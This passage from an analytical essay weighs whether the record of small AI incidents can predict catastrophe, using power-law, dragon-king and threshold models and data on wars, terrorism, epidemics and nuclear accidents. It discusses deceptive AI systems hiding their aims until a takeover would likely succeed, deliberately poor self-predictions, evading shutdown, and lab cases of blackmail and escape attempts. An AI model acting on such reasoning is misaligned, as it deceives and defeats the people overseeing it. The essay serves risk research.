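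If the 100 systems are copies that share one judgement, the chance of a premature attempt falls from 87% to 2%. Similarity also means an AI has less to lose by waiting, because a replacement or rival with the same goals is less of a threat to it, and copies may find it easier to act together. Hubinger concluded that by default people would get no warning shot for deception, meaning no obvious real-world harm from a deployed model that was trying to evade detection.

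The AI researcher Rohin Shah disagreed in the comments. He expected systems to share algorithms but differ in their final training, which adapts them to particular tasks, and he thought this training would strongly affect their alignment. He also saw no reason for misaligned systems to all have the same wrong goals. Even identical systems can conflict if they have selfish goals, as people often do. Hubinger replied that a system's goals would be determined by the training that makes it generally capable, and that adapting it to a task would only direct its abilities.

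Kokotajlo defended Hubinger with a comparison to fighter planes. The Spitfire, the Messerschmitt 109 and the Japanese Zero came from rival countries but were very similar, because rivals in close competition tend to adopt the same designs. Another participant answered that vehicles as a whole are very diverse, and that many specialised models, trained in different ways, could each produce a warning shot and would find it hard to coordinate. Someone else pointed out that the Manhattan Project developed two different designs of atomic bomb at once, and that both worked.

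The comparison with fighter planes supports the claim that models will be similar in design, but Hubinger's conclusion also requires them to have similar goals and judgement. Copies of one model probably do. It is much less clear that models from competing companies do, even if the companies use nearly the same methods.

Similarity between copies could also make a warning larger. In the 2% of cases where their shared judgement is badly overconfident, all 100 copies might attempt a takeover together and fail. Such a failure would be hard to dismiss as the fault of one defective system. If it did enough damage, it would fall in the middle of the severity curve, where there should be almost no incidents if the gap view is right.

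### Why the gap needs no jump in ability

Shah thought Hubinger's argument depended on an unstated assumption that AI systems as a group would jump suddenly from barely managing any deception to carrying out a coordinated takeover. He saw no reason to expect such a jump if each system improved gradually.

Kokotajlo answered with the analogy of a mutiny. A captain who suspects that the crew may rebel probably won't see small rebellions first. Morale falls a little each week, the captain becomes less popular, and more sailors learn that others feel as they do. These changes are gradual, but sailors who understand their situation keep quiet until there are enough of them to win. The captain then sees a sudden change, because the crew decides to rebel only once its chances are good enough.

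The model behaves in the same way. If the odds grow by 10% a month, an AI's chance of success takes more than five and a half years to climb from 1% to 90%, and never rises by more than 2.5 percentage points in a month. If the AI waits until that chance reaches 90%, it makes no attempts during that time and then makes one that will probably succeed. An analyst who looked only at incidents would see a jump, even though the AI's chances, if measured directly, would follow a smooth curve.

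Real mutinies can fail because a sailor informs the captain or a few impulsive sailors start too early. The analogy therefore fits AI systems that share a disposition better than a mixed population in which some would report the others.

Shah accepted that a successful takeover might come without a failed one before it, but he didn't think this meant there would be no serious deception on a smaller scale. People constantly deceive one another without having the power to take over the world, and he expected AI systems to do the same. Kokotajlo also expected such incidents if progress was slow and there were many different systems, but he thought those conditions were less likely than not.

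Shah also gave rough probabilities for what people would see, assuming no jump in ability and that the problem would still be unsolved when AI systems capable of each kind of harm were doing a significant amount of work. He put the chance of minor damage at 95%, of acts comparable to crimes such as embezzlement at 90%, of major damage that would be huge news at 60%, and of a failed attempt to take over the world at 20%. These are personal guesses, but they show that someone can doubt there will be a failed takeover attempt and still expect plenty of serious but lesser incidents.

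### Warnings from weaker systems

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more recent case for the gap in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They answer "Maybe" on a page called *Will there be warning shots?*, but they are confident that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would not give one. They argue that an AI able to kill everyone wouldn't make a clumsy mistake that let people shut it down at the last moment. They therefore expect any clear AI disaster to come from a much weaker system.

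They also reject the idea that harm must rise in proportion to ability. They write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to being hominids didn't travel a tenth of the distance to the moon. The analogy shows that a gap is possible, but not that one is likely. Rockets that couldn't reach the moon, for example, could still explode or hit a city.

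Yudkowsky and Soares allow for terrible events short of takeover. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon that kills a large part of the population. This would fill much of the gap on a severity curve, but the cause would be human malice with help from a weak AI. In a mixture model, it would count as a different kind of event from a takeover, even if the two were close in size. They worry that AI companies would draw the wrong lesson from it, such as that they must hurry to build AI that can defend against pandemics.

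Even a relevant warning might not help much if nobody could trace its cause. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers identified damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line as the probable source and changed the spacecraft. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers can't examine their systems this way and instead retrain them until the bad behaviour becomes rare. They point out that in laboratory tests, AI systems have already tried to blackmail people and escape from servers, and the public has reacted little.

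### What could count against the view

If the gap view is right, ordinary mishaps will become less frequent for a given amount of use as AI improves, and serious incidents will mostly come from error, misuse or systems too weak to understand their position. Misbehaviour should decline first where an AI expects people to notice it. Systems that can judge their own chances should make few or no failed takeover attempts.

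The gap view is hard to test because it predicts an incident record with no sign of a coming takeover. People who think AI systems have no wish to take over expect the same record, so the absence of warning signs does little to show which view is right. Only a successful takeover would fully confirm the gap view, and by then it would be too late to use the result.

Incidents could still count against the gap view, most of all a series of deliberate, increasingly serious crimes by capable AI systems that had good reason to expect people to stop them. If an AI embezzled money without knowing that auditors would check the accounts, that would be weak evidence, since the view allows for clumsy crimes by weak systems. But if it understood the audit, expected to be caught and stole anyway, the argument for waiting would have failed in that case. The same test applies to the incidents that AI agents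 caused in 2026.

Defenders of this view could dismiss any number of middling incidents by saying that the systems involved were still too weak to count. For such incidents to be able to refute the view, defenders would need to state in advance how capable a system must be before they expect it to wait, and in what kinds of task.

Researchers can test this view's assumptions without waiting for a takeover attempt. They can ask AI systems to predict their success at long, unfamiliar tasks and compare the predictions with the results. If systems became steadily more capable but remained badly overconfident, this would weaken Kokotajlo's claim that they will know when to wait. Accurate predictions would be harder to interpret, because an AI could predict its success at programming tasks well but still misjudge its chances of taking over. An AI that wanted to seem harmless might also make poor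 predictions on purpose. Researchers can also check whether models from competing companies misbehave in the same circumstances and whether they report one another, which bears on Hubinger's claim about their similarity.

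## The view that the curve breaks above a threshold

Unlike the gap view, the threshold view expects medium-sized events. It differs from the one-process view in holding that the curve breaks above some size, where harm causes further harm or can no longer be stopped.

The threshold view also implies a gap, but higher up the curve, between the threshold and the maximum. Seismologists have debated a similar idea for decades. According to *Haicheng and Tangshan Earthquakes as potential Dragon-Kings* (2025), some studies of individual faults predict that small and moderate earthquakes follow a power law, the largest form a separate group, and few fall in between.

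### Dragon kings

In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009), the physicist Didier Sornette used the name *dragon kings* for extreme events that an amplifying mechanism makes much larger than expected from the curve of smaller events. "King" refers to monarchs whose fortunes exceed anything expected from the distribution of their subjects' wealth, and "dragon" to an animal of a different kind from the rest.

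Materials under load are his clearest example. Small cracks make recordable sounds whose energies follow a power law. The final break releases many times more energy than the largest crack before it. In their review *Dragon-kings*, Sornette and Ouillon (2012) describe one explanation from experiments on rock, which is that a fracture is hard to stop once it grows past a critical size.

Sornette contrasts dragon kings with the *black swans* of Nassim Taleb's 2007 book, which are rare, high-impact events that nobody foresees. In his account, black swans lie on the same curve as small events and differ from them only in size. A great earthquake is then a small earthquake that didn't stop, and nobody can tell at the start how far it will go. A dragon king has its own mechanism, so someone who understood that mechanism might foresee the event. If Sornette is right, catastrophes are more likely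 than the curve implies but also easier to predict. In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) he says his group warned in advance of the 2006 peak in American house prices and of major falls in Chinese shares, though this is his own account.

Stock market crashes show how analysts can miss such a mechanism. Sornette notes that the Nasdaq index falls 10% in a day about once in four years, or one trading day in 1,000. If days were independent, three such falls in a row would happen about once in four million years. Yet many crashes of 30% or more have occurred in recent decades, because during a crash one loss makes the next more likely. An analyst who plots daily losses would count such a crash as three large events instead of one enormous one. Similarly, a record of AI incidents could hide a dragon king if it split a chain of failures into separate entries.

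The best evidence that a mechanism can change the curve comes from an experiment on rats, which Sornette also describes. His theory predicts that very large events will appear when the parts of a system interact strongly and are similar to one another. Osorio and colleagues gave rats a drug that makes neurons excite each other more. In nine rats on low doses, the energies of seizures followed a power law. In 19 rats on the highest doses they could tolerate, the energies followed a power law with an excess of very large seizures. Because the researchers chose the doses, they had an explanation for the excess that didn't depend on the shape of the curve. If advanced AI systems are much alike, as Hubinger predicts, they would meet one of the theory's two conditions, but AI systems are very different from rat neurons.

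### How to test for one

Pisarenko and Sornette (2011), in *Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions*, propose a test that needs only a few tens of events. An analyst ranks the events from largest to smallest, takes the logarithm of each size, and measures the gaps between neighbours. Under a power law, the gap between the $k$-th and the next event averages $1/(k\mu)$, so multiplying it by $k$ gives every gap the same expected size. To test whether the largest event is an outlier, the analyst divides the first of these adjusted gaps by the average of the others:

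$$T = \frac{z_1}{\text{average of } z_2, \ldots, z_n}, \qquad z_k = k\,(\ln x_k - \ln x_{k+1}),$$

where $x_k$ is the $k$-th largest size and the last gap runs down to the minimum size. If all the events come from one power law, $T$ follows a known distribution (the $F$-distribution), whatever the value of $\mu$. The probability of a ratio at least this large is

$$p = \left(1 + \frac{T}{n-1}\right)^{-(n-1)}.$$

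Pisarenko and Sornette treat $p$ below 0.10 as a sign of a dragon king. By this standard, London is a dragon king among British cities, though in a second test it qualified only marginally, with $p$ = 0.098. They found no dragon kings among American or German cities.

Heavy tails make the test weak, because a power law with a low exponent already produces events so large that it is hard for one to stand out. With 21 events and $\mu = 0.74$, the largest typically has to be about 27 times the size of the second largest before $p$ falls below 0.10, and about 79 times for the more common standard of 0.05. With $\mu = 1.5$, a factor of five would be enough to reach 0.10.

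The result also depends on which curve the analyst takes as normal. Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, used a different test to examine 1,543 falls in the Nasdaq index between 1971 and 2000. Nearly all of the largest 10% were outliers when they fitted a curve to all the falls, but none were when they fitted the same type of curve only to the large falls, leaving out the top 1%. They concluded that dragon kings are "a model dependent feature" and that a heavier-tailed curve would probably fit better. Sornette and Ouillon read the same result as evidence of two groups of falls with different mechanisms. The data fit both readings, so choosing between them requires evidence about the mechanisms.

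Sornette later helped to document some of these weaknesses. Wheatley and Sornette (2015), in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, show that the original test can miss two very large events of similar size because the gap between them is small. They also simulated samples of 30 events with no outliers but a fatter tail than their tests assumed. In one case, a standard check failed to detect the wrong curve half the time, and the tests then gave false alarms in 30–50% of samples instead of the intended 10%. They propose better tests and report outliers in several fields, including nuclear accidents. But such tests can only assess events that have already happened, so if no AI catastrophe is in the record, they can't show whether one would be a dragon king.

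### Perrier's model of a threshold crossing

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models the threshold idea mathematically, without incident data. The model has a *control parameter*, $a$, which could stand for the computing power behind an AI system, how independently it acts, or the intensity of attacks on its safeguards. Perrier doesn't specify which. While $a$ is below a critical value $a_c$, the system rests in a safe state, like a ball at the bottom of a hollow. Above $a_c$, the hollow disappears and the ball rolls to a distant resting place.

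The control parameter fluctuates at random, so even if it is usually safe, it has some chance of crossing $a_c$. Damage $Y$ is zero below the threshold and depends on the new resting place above it. Perrier's theorem connects the chance of large damage with the chance of a crossing:

$$\Pr(Y > y) = \Pr\big(a \ge a_c + \eta(y)\big).$$

Here $\eta(y)$ is how far past the threshold $a_c$ the parameter $a$ must go before damage exceeds $y$. If $\eta(y)$ shrinks to zero as $y$ grows, the chance of extreme damage approaches the chance of crossing the threshold at all. Keeping $a$ away from $a_c$ would then limit the chance of catastrophe.

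Perrier's example doesn't meet this condition. It uses the *fold*, a standard form from the mathematics of sudden transitions, in which the distance to the new state grows as the square root of $a - a_c$. Crossing the threshold slightly therefore does little damage, and $\eta(y)$ grows with $y$. Suppose $a$ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is 3 above the average, and damage equals the square of that distance. The chance of a crossing is about 1 in 740, but the chance of damage above 1 is about 1 in 32,000. Perrier also derives a power-law tail for damage, but in the fold case this requires the control parameter to have a power-law tail too.

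The two probabilities do match in the simpler case where every crossing, however slight, causes damage of at least $D$. The chance of damage above any size up to $D$ then equals the chance of a crossing, which appears as a flat stretch on a severity curve. The model doesn't cover the small incidents below the threshold, so an analyst has to get that part of the curve from somewhere else.

### What a break does to the odds

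The exponent from the cyber insurance claims, $\mu = 0.74$, can supply the missing part. Suppose that harm has a maximum of 100 million times the base size. If the curve continues unbroken, the chance that an event reaches the maximum is

$$\left(10^8\right)^{-0.74} = 10^{-5.92} \approx \frac{1}{830{,}000}.$$

Now suppose that every event that reaches 10,000 times the base size runs on to the maximum. The chance of the maximum is then just the chance of reaching the threshold:

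$$\left(10^4\right)^{-0.74} = 10^{-2.96} \approx \frac{1}{900}.$$

The break makes the worst outcome about 900 times more likely, though the two curves are identical for every event below the threshold.

Assuming that every event above the threshold escalates beyond the original curve may be too pessimistic. In the table, only some of these events do, and the rest follow the original curve. Average severity is given in multiples of the base size.

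| Share of events at the threshold that run on | Chance of the maximum per event | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 830,000 | 460 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 435,000 | 570 |
| 1% | 1 in 82,000 | 1,550 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,000 | 11,400 |
| All | 1 in 900 | 110,000 |

An analyst needs two numbers, and small events help with one of them. They show how quickly events become rarer with size, which gives an estimate of how often one should reach the threshold. Extrapolating only to the threshold makes this estimate less sensitive to errors in the exponent than the one-process estimate. If the true exponent were 0.84, the threshold estimate of 1 in 900 would be too high by a factor of 2.5, while the one-process estimate of 1 in 830,000 would be too high by a factor of 6.3.

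The other number is the share of events reaching the threshold that continue past it. Only events that reach the threshold provide direct evidence about this share, however many smaller incidents are recorded. It would take about 9,000 incidents to produce ten such events. If none of the ten continued past the threshold, the true share could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

This calculation assumes that the threshold is a fixed event size, but it could depend on the condition of society. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes an "accumulative" path to catastrophe, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken institutions until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. In her imagined 2040, manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and mass unemployment have worn down trust and the economy, so a cyberattack that society would have absorbed in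 2025 might be enough to cause collapse. The threshold would then keep falling as society weakened, and we could not detect this from the sizes of past events.

### Can a threshold be more than an excuse?

Any record fits this view if the threshold is just above the worst event so far. If a larger event then happens without escalating further, proponents can move the threshold up. The AI literature does little to prevent this. Kasirzadeh leaves the values of her critical thresholds for other work, and Perrier doesn't settle what the control parameter measures. In the earlier *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025), Perrier takes known failure data for warehouse machinery and adds a small probability of extreme failure for an AI-driven robot. Experts can choose that probability by judgement and revise it when data arrive. This is a reasonable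 way to explore a risk, but it can't be evidence that the break exists.

Sornette and Ouillon recount that earthquake researchers used the idea of separate, "characteristic" large earthquakes to forecast which zones were most dangerous, and that later earthquakes did not match the forecasts. The same idea led planners to treat a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Tohoku, Japan, as essentially impossible until one struck in 2011. Although Sornette invented the term dragon king, he and Ouillon concluded that current uses of the hypothesis could not be supported. A mistaken belief in a break can therefore also make people feel too safe, if they think they know how large an event can get.

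Defenders of the threshold view can reply that some thresholds follow from a mechanism that people can describe in advance. Losing the ability to shut a system down is the most plausible such threshold for AI. As long as operators can switch a system off, the harm depends largely on how quickly they notice the problem. If the system has copies on servers they can't reach, or if a hospital network would fail without it, noticing quickly no longer helps much. The Institute for Security and Technology's severity scale already has a boundary of this kind, since one of its steps depends on whether people can still reverse the situation.

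This reply is right but incomplete, because losing control of a system isn't enough for harm to reach the maximum. Computer worms have spread beyond their creators' control and still done limited damage, because they ran out of vulnerable machines or people repaired the flaw they used. A threshold worth testing must also require that the harm keeps growing faster than people can contain it. Sornette (2026), in *Toward a Geopolitical Crisis Observatory*, suggests watching for a similar point in political crises, when each new disturbance produces a disproportionate response.

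With both conditions stated in advance, incidents could count against the view. If several AI systems escaped shutdown and kept growing, but the harm still levelled off well below the maximum, that threshold would be wrong. Developers can also measure part of the first condition without an accident, by trying to shut down every copy of a deployed system in a drill and timing how long it takes. A successful drill would be weaker evidence than a failed one, because a system of the kind Bostrom describes would cooperate until it no longer had to.

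## Whether the worst disasters in other fields fit the curve of the small ones

Wars, terrorist attacks, epidemics and nuclear accidents have long records that include catastrophes, which the AI record so far lacks. An analyst can fit a curve to the smaller events there and see where the largest ones fall. If the worst disasters usually lay on the curve, the one-process view would be a sensible starting point for AI, but if they usually lay above it, the threshold view would be a better guess. They can also lie below it, when something stops events from growing.

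### How to fit the curve

A common way to estimate a power law's exponent is to plot the events on logarithmic axes and measure the slope of the best-fitting straight line. This often gives the wrong exponent. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman generated 10,000 values from a power law with $\mu = 1.5$, but straight lines fitted to histograms of those values gave exponents between 0.2 and 0.5. The error margins were so small that the estimates looked reliable. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* also warns that such fits "can be grossly erroneous."

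A straight plot also doesn't prove that the data follow a power law. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, and all three plots looked roughly straight. Instead of relying on such plots, they proposed a four-step procedure.

1. **Choose the cutoff.** The analyst tries each possible value of $x_{\min}$, fits a power law to the events above it, and measures the largest vertical distance between the fitted curve and the data. The cutoff with the smallest distance wins. A cutoff that is too low lets in events that don't follow the power law, and one that is too high wastes data.
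2. **Estimate the exponent.** The analyst picks the exponent that makes the observed events most probable, a method called *maximum likelihood*. For $n$ events above the cutoff, this gives

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln (x_i / x_{\min})},$$

with a standard error of about $\hat{\mu}/\sqrt{n}$.

3. **Test the fit.** A computer generates thousands of synthetic records that follow the fitted power law above the cutoff and resemble the real data below it. The analyst fits each one from scratch and counts how many lie further from their own best curve than the real data do from theirs. If that share, $p$, is 0.1 or less, the power law is out.
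4. **Compare rivals.** The analyst calculates how probable the data are under the power law and under other curves, such as the lognormal and the power law with a cutoff, and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

For example, take four events that are 2, 3, 10 and 100 times the cutoff. Their logarithms add up to 8.7, so $\hat{\mu} = 4/8.7 = 0.46$, with a standard error of 0.23. If the largest event had been ten times larger, the estimate would have fallen only to 0.36.

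Passing the test is only weak evidence for a power law. Clauset and colleagues examined 24 data sets and found 17 consistent with a power law, but only the frequencies of words in English text clearly supported it over every alternative. They could rule out the lognormal for only one data set, the sizes of web downloads, which didn't fit a power law either.

*Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (Corral and González, 2018) reports that the procedure rejected simulated data that had a power-law tail, and that it can't handle a power law that stops at some maximum size.

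The size of the largest event also barely affects the test, and this weakness matters more here. In a record with 1,000 events above the cutoff, the largest accounts for only a thousandth of the height of the curve, even if it is ten or a hundred times too big. An analyst has to examine the worst disaster separately to find out whether it fits.

### Wars

The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson studied wars fought between 1820 and 1945 and claimed that their sizes follow a power law and that new ones break out at random at a constant rate. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested these claims on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, a power law with $\mu = 0.53$ fits well ($p = 0.78$). Below that size, the curve bends slightly, which Clauset thinks may mean that smaller wars arise differently.

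The Second World War fits this curve. It caused 16.6 million battle deaths, over 2,000 times the cutoff, but under the fitted curve there is about a 57% chance that at least one of 51 wars would be that large.

But large changes can go undetected in a record of this length. Wars with more than about 26,600 battle deaths began once every 6.2 years on average before 1940 and once every 12.8 years afterwards. Clauset simulated histories in which the odds of war never changed, and 62% of them contained a period at least as peaceful as the one after 1940. The lull would have to last about a century beyond 2003 before statisticians could distinguish it from luck. Since two centuries of war data aren't enough to tell whether the odds halved, a few years of AI incident data are unlikely to be enough to detect a change in the severity curve.

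Analysts can also get different exponents from the same wars. One list covers 1816 to 1980 and measures deaths relative to the population of the warring countries. Roberts and Turcotte estimated a density exponent of 1.4 from the slope of a plot of this data, while Newman got 1.8 by maximum likelihood. Clauset and colleagues used a fuller procedure and got 1.7, plus or minus 0.2. The tail exponent is one less than the density exponent, so the three estimates put it between 0.4 and 0.8. A war a thousand times larger is 16 times rarer if the tail exponent is 0.4, and about 250 times rarer if it is 0.8.

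Cirillo and Taleb estimated their exponent of about 0.67 from the 331 conflicts in their list that each killed more than 25,000 people. The estimate barely changes when they randomly delete up to a tenth of these conflicts or use other historians' death tolls. They also point out that an ancient war in Italy could not have killed anyone in Australia, whereas a modern war could reach everyone. Most of the wars in their data therefore happened when the largest possible war was smaller than it is now.

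Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, studied why some wars become so large. Using data from 1946 to 2008, they divided each year's battle deaths by the previous year's. Large wars became large by escalating. They were not unusually long and did not usually start with intense fighting. In any further year of war, deaths had about a 10% chance of doubling and a 1% chance of rising tenfold or more.

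Wars were about as likely to de-escalate as to escalate, except that civil wars tended to de-escalate once they were killing more than about 500 people a year. Very large civil wars are also rarer than Richardson's pattern for interstate wars would suggest. The researchers found no such tendency in large wars between states. They suggest this is because rebels run out of recruits and money, while states can tax, conscript and bring in allies.

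To test this explanation, they simulated wars by drawing a duration, a first-year death toll and a series of yearly changes from the record. The simulation closely reproduced the sizes of civil wars. For interstate wars, they got the best match by raising the first-year tolls twentyfold and applying two changes per year, though they note that other adjustments also work. The interstate data are also thin, with 97 yearly changes from 18 wars, compared with 1,415 from 188 civil wars, so they could have missed a mild tendency for large interstate wars to shrink. The evidence that escalation makes wars large is therefore stronger than the evidence that nothing slows escalation in interstate wars.

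### Terrorist attacks

The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed 2,749 people in New York. The next largest attack in a record of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, killed about 500. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) tested whether September 11 was an outlier. They removed September 11 from the data, fitted curves to the remaining attacks with at least ten deaths, and calculated the chance that a record of this length would contain an attack that large. They repeated this on thousands of resampled versions of the data to allow for uncertainty in the fit.

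The power law, with $\mu = 1.4$, gives a 30% chance of an attack of this size, or 35% if the cutoff can vary. The lognormal and the *stretched exponential*, which both fall faster than a power law in the far tail, give 11% and 19%. All three curves allow for such an attack, so the conclusion is stronger than if it depended on the power law.

Under Pisarenko and Sornette's dragon-king test, however, September 11 narrowly qualifies as an outlier. It was about 5.5 times the size of the second largest attack, Sinjar. With $\mu = 1.4$, the chance of a ratio at least this large is $5.5^{-1.4}$, or about 9%, just under their 10% threshold. A slightly higher death toll for Sinjar would reverse the result. The gap between the two attacks is surprising, but the record had a fair chance of containing an attack as large as September 11.

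### From bombings to extinction

Since the curve copes with September 11, it is tempting to extend it. Suppose there are 2,000 deadly attacks a year, about the rate in 2007, and 8.3% of them kill at least ten people, as in the record. Over 50 years that makes about 8,270 attacks above the cutoff. The expected number that kill all 8 billion people alive is

$$8{,}270 \times \left(\frac{8 \times 10^{9}}{10}\right)^{-1.4} \approx 3 \times 10^{-9},$$

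or a chance of about 3 in a billion.

This number is not trustworthy, because an attack that killed everyone would be about three million times larger than September 11, and at that scale a small error in the exponent changes the estimate enormously. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch found in earlier work that the density exponent for terrorism had drifted between about 1.75 and 2.75 over the decades. The same calculation gives a chance of about 1 in 600 at the low end of that range and about 2 in a trillion at the high end.

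The same calculation can give contradictory results. Clauset and Woodard also fitted a curve to international attacks alone, in which attackers and targets come from different countries. These make up 12% of the record and have a heavier tail, with $\mu = 0.93$. This curve gives a 47% chance of an attack the size of September 11, compared with 30% for all attacks together. Extended to extinction, and assuming international attacks remain 12% of 2,000 attacks a year, it gives a chance of about 5 in a million. That is over a thousand times the chance for all attacks, which include the international ones. The two curves differ by less than a factor of two at the edge of the data, so the much larger disagreement further out can't be seen in the data.

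Terrorism includes attacks with very different weapons. Attacks with guns, knives and explosives have a thinner tail than attacks with unconventional weapons, which are much rarer. No number of bombings could kill everyone, so an attack that did would probably use something like an engineered disease. The curve for all attacks is based almost entirely on bombings and shootings, so it provides almost no information about how often people will attempt anything of that kind. Estimating the odds of an AI takeover from a record made up mostly of deepfakes and minor car accidents would have the same problem.

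Even short-term forecasts depend on the future resembling the past. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), a response to the terrorism paper, gives the example of a forecaster in 1864 who used only history to estimate how many American presidents would be killed in office over the next 40 years. The forecaster would have predicted none, but three were killed.

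### Epidemics

In a 2020 paper on 72 epidemics, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19, Cirillo and Taleb claimed that deaths follow a power law with a tail so heavy that the average is infinite. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted a lognormal to the same data and found that it described the full range very well ($p = 0.95$). He then simulated 72 epidemics from that lognormal and applied Cirillo and Taleb's checks. The simulated data looked just as heavy-tailed, although a lognormal always has a finite average.

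The power law is a plausible fit only for the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than about 350,000 deaths. When Corral included smaller ones, the lognormal fitted significantly better. The estimated exponent also keeps rising as the cutoff rises, as it would if the true curve were lognormal. Corral doesn't claim the power law is wrong for the largest epidemics, and 21 events are too few to rule it out.

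The choice between a power law and a lognormal matters most for the largest epidemics. Above 33,000 deaths, Corral's power law has $\mu = 0.344$. Under it, an epidemic of at least that size is about four times as likely to kill more than 330 million people as under his lognormal, and about 14 times as likely to kill more than 3.3 billion. Both curves fit past epidemics, so health planners can't choose between them on statistics alone.

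### Nuclear accidents

Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of a major accident by listing the ways equipment and operators can fail and multiplying the probabilities. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) compared these estimates with 99 accidents and incidents at nuclear facilities, most of which caused at least \$50,000 of damage. The losses followed a power law with $\mu$ of about 0.7. Events that cost over a billion dollars were about a hundred times more frequent than the engineers' models implied.

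They also found that after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the rate of incidents fell by roughly 70%, but the shape of the curve did not detectably change. If the shape really stayed the same, operators had become better at preventing incidents but no better at stopping them from growing, and large accidents became roughly 70% rarer too. That would support trying to reduce catastrophic risk by preventing small failures. But the evidence for an unchanged shape is limited. In a comparison of periods with 25 events each, the standard error on an exponent of 0.7 is 0.14, so fairly large changes could go undetected.

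Sornette and colleagues explain the power law with a simple model, in which an incident gets past one safety barrier after another. Suppose the chance of getting past each barrier is $\beta$ and the damage grows by a factor $\Lambda$ each time. The chance of getting past $n$ barriers is $\beta^n$ and the damage is then about $\Lambda^n$, so

$$\mu = \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{\ln \Lambda}.$$

If damage doubles at each step, an exponent of $\mu = 0.7$ means that each barrier fails 62% of the time. Preventing incidents from starting doesn't change $\mu$, but better barriers raise it. If barriers failed only half the time, $\mu$ would be 1, and a loss a thousand times larger would be 1,000 times rarer instead of 126 times rarer.

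Later work found that the worst nuclear accidents did not fit the single curve found in this analysis. Wheatley and Sornette reported these outliers, and found them again in a later study with Benjamin Sovacool, who had compiled the original 99 events. By their reading, the worst accidents are larger than even a heavy-tailed power law predicts. Sornette also worked on the earlier analysis, so the change in his conclusion shows how much the result depends on the choice of events and test.

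### Earthquakes, fires and storms

Records of natural hazards are far larger, but statisticians still disagree about which curve fits them. Clauset and colleagues analysed 19,302 Californian earthquakes and firmly rejected a pure power law in favour of one with a cutoff. Corral and González used a different procedure and concluded that Californian earthquakes follow a power law with no cutoff. They found that earthquakes worldwide follow two power laws, with one exponent for smaller quakes and another for larger ones.

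Researchers agree more widely that, for some hazards, the largest events are rarer than a power law fitted to the smaller ones predicts. Corral and González found that rainfall and tropical cyclones follow a power law only up to a point, and that a lognormal distribution describes wildfires better, although part of the wildfire range can look like a power law. Tests by Clauset and colleagues confirm the downward bend in Newman's plot of American wildfires.

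Impact fireballs, which are small asteroids that burn up in the atmosphere, follow a power law without a cutoff. Asteroids are also unusual because Earth has craters from impacts large enough to threaten humanity, so scientists can check the far end of the curve against them. The curves for other disasters end long before extinction.

The table brings the results together.

| Record | Events in the tail | Tail exponent ($\mu$) | Where the largest events fall |
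|---|---|---|---|
| Wars between states, 1823–2003 | 51 of 95 | 0.53 | On the curve |
| War deaths relative to population, 1816–1980 | 70 of 115 | 0.4 to 0.8, depending on method | Power law and lognormal both fit |
| Conflicts since AD 1 | 331 of 565 | 0.67 | On the curve, until world population limits it |
| Civil wars, 1946–2008 | no cutoff used | none fitted | Below the pattern for wars between states |
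| Terrorist attacks, 1968–2007 | about 1,100 of 13,274 | 1.4 | On the curve, or marginally above it |
| Epidemics since 429 BC | 21 of 72 | rises with the cutoff | Power law and lognormal both fit |
| Nuclear accidents | 99 | 0.7 | On the curve in 2012, above it in later work |
| Californian earthquakes | 11,697 of 19,302 | 0.64 | Disputed |
| American wildfires, 1986–1996 | 521 of 203,785 | 1.2 | Below the curve |

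Heavy tails are common in these fields, and breaks upward are rarer than breaks downward. But researchers chose to study these fields partly because they expected heavy tails, so the table can't show how likely a new field such as AI is to behave the same way. It is more useful as a source of explanations.

### What goes with a break, and what AI shares

The curve bends down when a growing event runs short of something it needs, such as recruits for a rebellion or fuel for a fire. An AI system that its operators can switch off faces similar limits. A faulty coding assistant, for example, can damage only what its permissions let it reach, and a bigger incident alerts more people who can stop it. As long as these limits hold, extending the curve of small malfunctions would probably exaggerate the risk of enormous ones.

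Wars between states can draw in more resources as they grow. So would an AI system that could copy itself to new servers, or steal money and spend it on computing power. Its chance of growing further might be about the same at every size, which would keep the curve straight until the system ran out of computers or victims. If each success also made the next one easier, the curve would bend upward.

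Safeguards that fail together can also make the worst disasters more common than the curve of small ones predicts. Sornette and colleagues criticise nuclear risk models for neglecting cascades and events, such as floods, that can affect a wide area at once. Suppose a system has five safeguards in a row and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, one fault in 100,000 gets past them all. If one fault in 1,000 also disables all five at once, disasters become about a hundred times more common, and about 11 faults get past every safeguard for each one that the last safeguard stops. The number of faults that get past only one or two safeguards hardly changes, so the problem would not show up in a record of minor incidents. AI developers run this risk if they use copies of one model both to do the work and to check it.

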